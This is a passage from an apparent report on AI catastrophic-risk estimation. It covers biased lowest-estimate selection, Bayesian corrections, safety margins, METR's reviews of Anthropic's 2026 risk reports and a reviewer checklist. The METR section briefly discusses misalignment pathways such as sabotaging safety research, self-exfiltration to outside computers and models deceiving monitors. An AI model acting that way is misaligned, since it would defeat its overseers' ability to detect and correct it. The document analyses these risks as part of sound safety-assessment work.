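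Aviation's limit also depends on engineers recognising which failures are catastrophic. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) reports that Boeing rated an unintended activation of the 737 MAX's flight-control software as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore did not apply. Faulty data from a single sensor activated the software before two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people.

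Aircraft makers also have to show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Touzet and colleagues found the same combination of firm guarantees and probability estimates in all five industries they examined: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. They recommend it for AI, but point out that strong guarantees are hard to give because developers cannot inspect an AI system's logic as engineers can inspect a design. Developers could already adopt a weaker version by refusing to release any system in which one safeguard's failure would be enough to allow a catastrophe. This rule needs no probabilities, although someone still has to think of the ways a safeguard could fail.

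### Choosing the option with the lowest estimate

Developers often use risk estimates to choose among several options, such as different sets of safeguards. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the estimate for the chosen option will on average be too favourable, even if every estimate is unbiased. For risk, the proof takes three steps:

1. Call the option with the lowest true risk the best one. Its estimate is unbiased, so on average it equals the best option's true risk.
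2. The team chooses the option with the lowest estimate, so the chosen estimate can never be higher than the best option's estimate. On average, it is therefore no higher than the best option's true risk.
3. The chosen option's true risk cannot be lower than the best option's, so on average the chosen estimate is no higher than the true risk of the option it describes.

The bias grows with the number of options and the size of the errors. Suppose every option has a true risk of 10 in a million. A thorough analysis is equally likely to give 5 or 15, and a hurried one 1 or 19, so both are right on average.

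| Number of options | Average of the lowest estimate, thorough analysis | Average of the lowest estimate, hurried analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

With ten options, the hurried team will report about a tenth of the true risk. A shortage of time can therefore bias the reported risk downward even when it only makes each estimate less precise. The same thing happens if a team builds several risk models of one system and publishes the lowest result, or keeps adjusting a single model until the system passes.

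Comparing estimates with a fixed limit has a similar effect. Suppose the limit is 10 in a million and many developers submit systems with a true risk of 20 in a million. If thorough analyses give 15 or 25, every system fails. If hurried analyses give 1 or 39, half of the systems pass, each with a reported risk of 1 in a million. A developer whose system is over the limit therefore has a better chance of passing with a hurried analysis than with a thorough one.

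A team can still choose the option with the lowest estimated risk, because when the options really differ, that option will usually be safer than one picked at random. But the team needs a new estimate of that option's risk before comparing it with a limit, preferably from people who have not seen the first estimate.

If there is no time for that, Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what the analyst would have expected beforehand. If the prior expectation and the errors both follow normal distributions in powers of ten, the corrected estimate is

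corrected = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior, with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the typical spread of true risk among comparable systems and σ is the typical error of the analysis. Suppose comparable systems centre on 1 in 1,000 (a prior of −3) with a spread of one power of ten, and the analysis gives 1 in a million (−6). If the analysis is typically wrong by half a power of ten, w is 0.8 and the corrected figure is about 1 in 250,000. If it is typically wrong by two powers of ten, w is 0.2 and the corrected figure is about 1 in 4,000. These figures are medians, so the expected probabilities are higher. For AI, the prior is the weak point, because hardly anyone knows what the risk of comparable systems has been.

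### Adding a margin or stating the gaps

A team that knows its estimate is probably too low can multiply it by a safety margin, or it can report its best estimate along with what the model leaves out. A margin is simple and hard to overlook, and a regulator can apply it without understanding the model. But it can make the estimate far too high.

Suppose releasing a system would bring benefits worth $2 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The release is worthwhile if the annual probability of catastrophe is below 1 in 500. A model gives 1 in 5,000, but its users think there is a 2% chance that the true figure is 1 in 50. Averaging over both possibilities gives about 1 in 1,700, or an expected loss of about $600 million a year, so the release is still worthwhile. Adding a tenfold safety margin to that average would raise it to about 1 in 170 and stop the release, giving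 up an expected net benefit of about $1.4 billion a year.

Adding the margin is a mistake here because it counts the same doubt twice: the average already allows for the chance that the model is wrong. If the team put the chance that the true figure is 1 in 50 at 20% instead of 2%, the average would be about 1 in 240, and the release would fail even without a margin.

A safety margin is better stated openly than built into the inputs. Cautious inputs compound, as they did in NASA's Apollo analysis, and readers can't tell from the total by how much. The unbiased estimate is therefore a better starting point for calculating expected losses and for deciding what to work on over the next month.

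A margin can still make sense when the team cannot put a probability on what it has missed, or when the people who produced the estimate profit if the system passes. Regulators could make the margin depend on the quality of the analysis. For example, they could multiply an estimate by ten if it is unreviewed and by three if outside reviewers have checked it. Those numbers are arbitrary, but such a rule would give developers a reason to pay for better analysis, whereas a fixed limit can reward careless analysis. A society that is especially averse to irreversible disasters can set a stricter limit, which keeps value judgements out of the estimate.

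A useful risk report gives the expected value and the range, the scenarios the team dropped and why, and the share of the risk the team thinks it has covered. It should also give a lower bound on the risk, based on the chance that the model is wrong, so that readers don't take a result of 1 in a billion literally.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best public examples of outsiders judging such documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of July 15. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions) in words, as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research and an AI system copying itself to outside computers. It argues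 separately, under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient", that the risk from any other pathway is low.

That claim is Anthropic's version of a catch-all scenario, and including it in the argument is better practice than leaving it out. But the main support for it appears to be the care that went into the list, and the fault-tree experiments showed that careful people easily overlook missing branches.

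In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. The reviewers gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

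This last doubt matters most for the tail. Much of Anthropic's case rests on the absence of observed misbehaviour, which is evidence of safety only if the models cannot hide misbehaviour. Anthropic defends that assumption in its first claim and lists it among the report's limitations. If the models could deceive monitors, that would undermine several of its other claims at once.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Even with this limited access, they saw examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

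METR had more access for its next assessment, which concerned AI systems that automate AI research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers cannot easily check this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

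The review of Anthropic's February report is the clearest example of how a conclusion can be true without being well supported. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. METR criticised Anthropic's survey of its model's users for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". The report's argument concentrated on full automation, although AI could greatly speed up research, and so contribute to the danger, well before it automated everything. METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

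In an earlier review of Anthropic's case that one model was unlikely to commit sabotage, METR (2026) likewise accepted the conclusion while finding several of the supporting claims weak. It relied partly on several weeks of deployment without a major incident, which is little evidence about rare disasters. The model's limited capability is a better reason for confidence, but that reason doesn't carry over to the next model.

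Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can yet strictly verify such reports. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could check. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for a period of months. If so, a reviewer of a loss-of-control estimate should often conclude that the developer has not shown the system to be safe, without concluding that it is dangerous.

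### Reviewing a risk model in a day, a month or a year

A reviewer with one day should look for omissions before checking any arithmetic:

1. Write down what decision the estimate will inform and what limit applies, then calculate how much of the risk the model would have to cover. If the answer is more than half, few AI risk models could justify a pass, and the review can stop there.
2. Before opening the list of scenarios, write down the ten worst outcomes that come to mind, then look for them on the list. Reading the list first makes gaps harder to notice.
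3. Check the inputs and outputs for the signs in the table below.
4. Recalculate the most severe scenario as if its steps were as strongly linked as possible. If it now exceeds the limit, the result depends on an assumption of independence that the team needs to defend.
5. Ask how many models, versions and options the team tried, and how it chose the one it reported.

| Sign that the tail is missing | Where to look |
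|---|---|
| There is no catch-all scenario, or it has only the average loss of the listed ones | Scenario list |
| A probability is exactly zero, often because nothing happened in a few hundred tests | Inputs and leak terms |
| No simulated loss is much larger than the worst on record | Maximum of the simulation |
| The worst 1% of simulated years supply only a few per cent of the expected loss | Simulation runs, sorted by loss |
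| The headline figure is a median or a product of most likely values | Method for combining the inputs |

A thin tail in the simulation can be correct, because some harms have a natural maximum. The team should be able to say what that maximum is.

With a month, the reviewer can estimate how much risk the model left out, starting with a rough estimate for every combination of attacker, target and method. If the unmodelled combinations add up to more risk than the modelled ones, the reported total is of little use for judging safety. The reviewer should spend the remaining time on the few scenarios that could raise the total most. The reviewer can ask new experts to estimate the most influential quantities before showing them the old answers, and repeat a few capability tests with more attempts and better tools. Upper limits that rise with every new expert suggest the original estimate is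 too low. The reviewer should also ask to see any evidence the developer withheld from the public report.

In a year, a separate team can build its own model without seeing the first one and collect new data. Controlled studies are especially valuable. Jackson and colleagues expect that as attackers use AI more routinely, it will become harder to find out what they could do without it, so researchers may be able to measure uplift only by giving tasks to recruited participants with and without an AI system. These studies take months to organise, and their results can change every estimate that depends on the baseline.

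The team can also test the model by recording in advance how many incidents of each size it predicts for the coming year, then counting how many occur. The counts should all come from one source because, as Jackson and colleagues report, estimates of damage vary widely between sources. Suppose the model predicts 40 attacks that cost over $1 million, including 4 that cost over $10 million. If 40 occur but 12 of them cost over $10 million, the model predicted the total correctly but probably underestimates how often attacks are very costly. If the average were 4 and the attacks were independent, the chance of 12 or more would be only about 0.1%. A shared cause would make 12 more likely, so if several of the attacks have one, the team should check whether the model allows for it.
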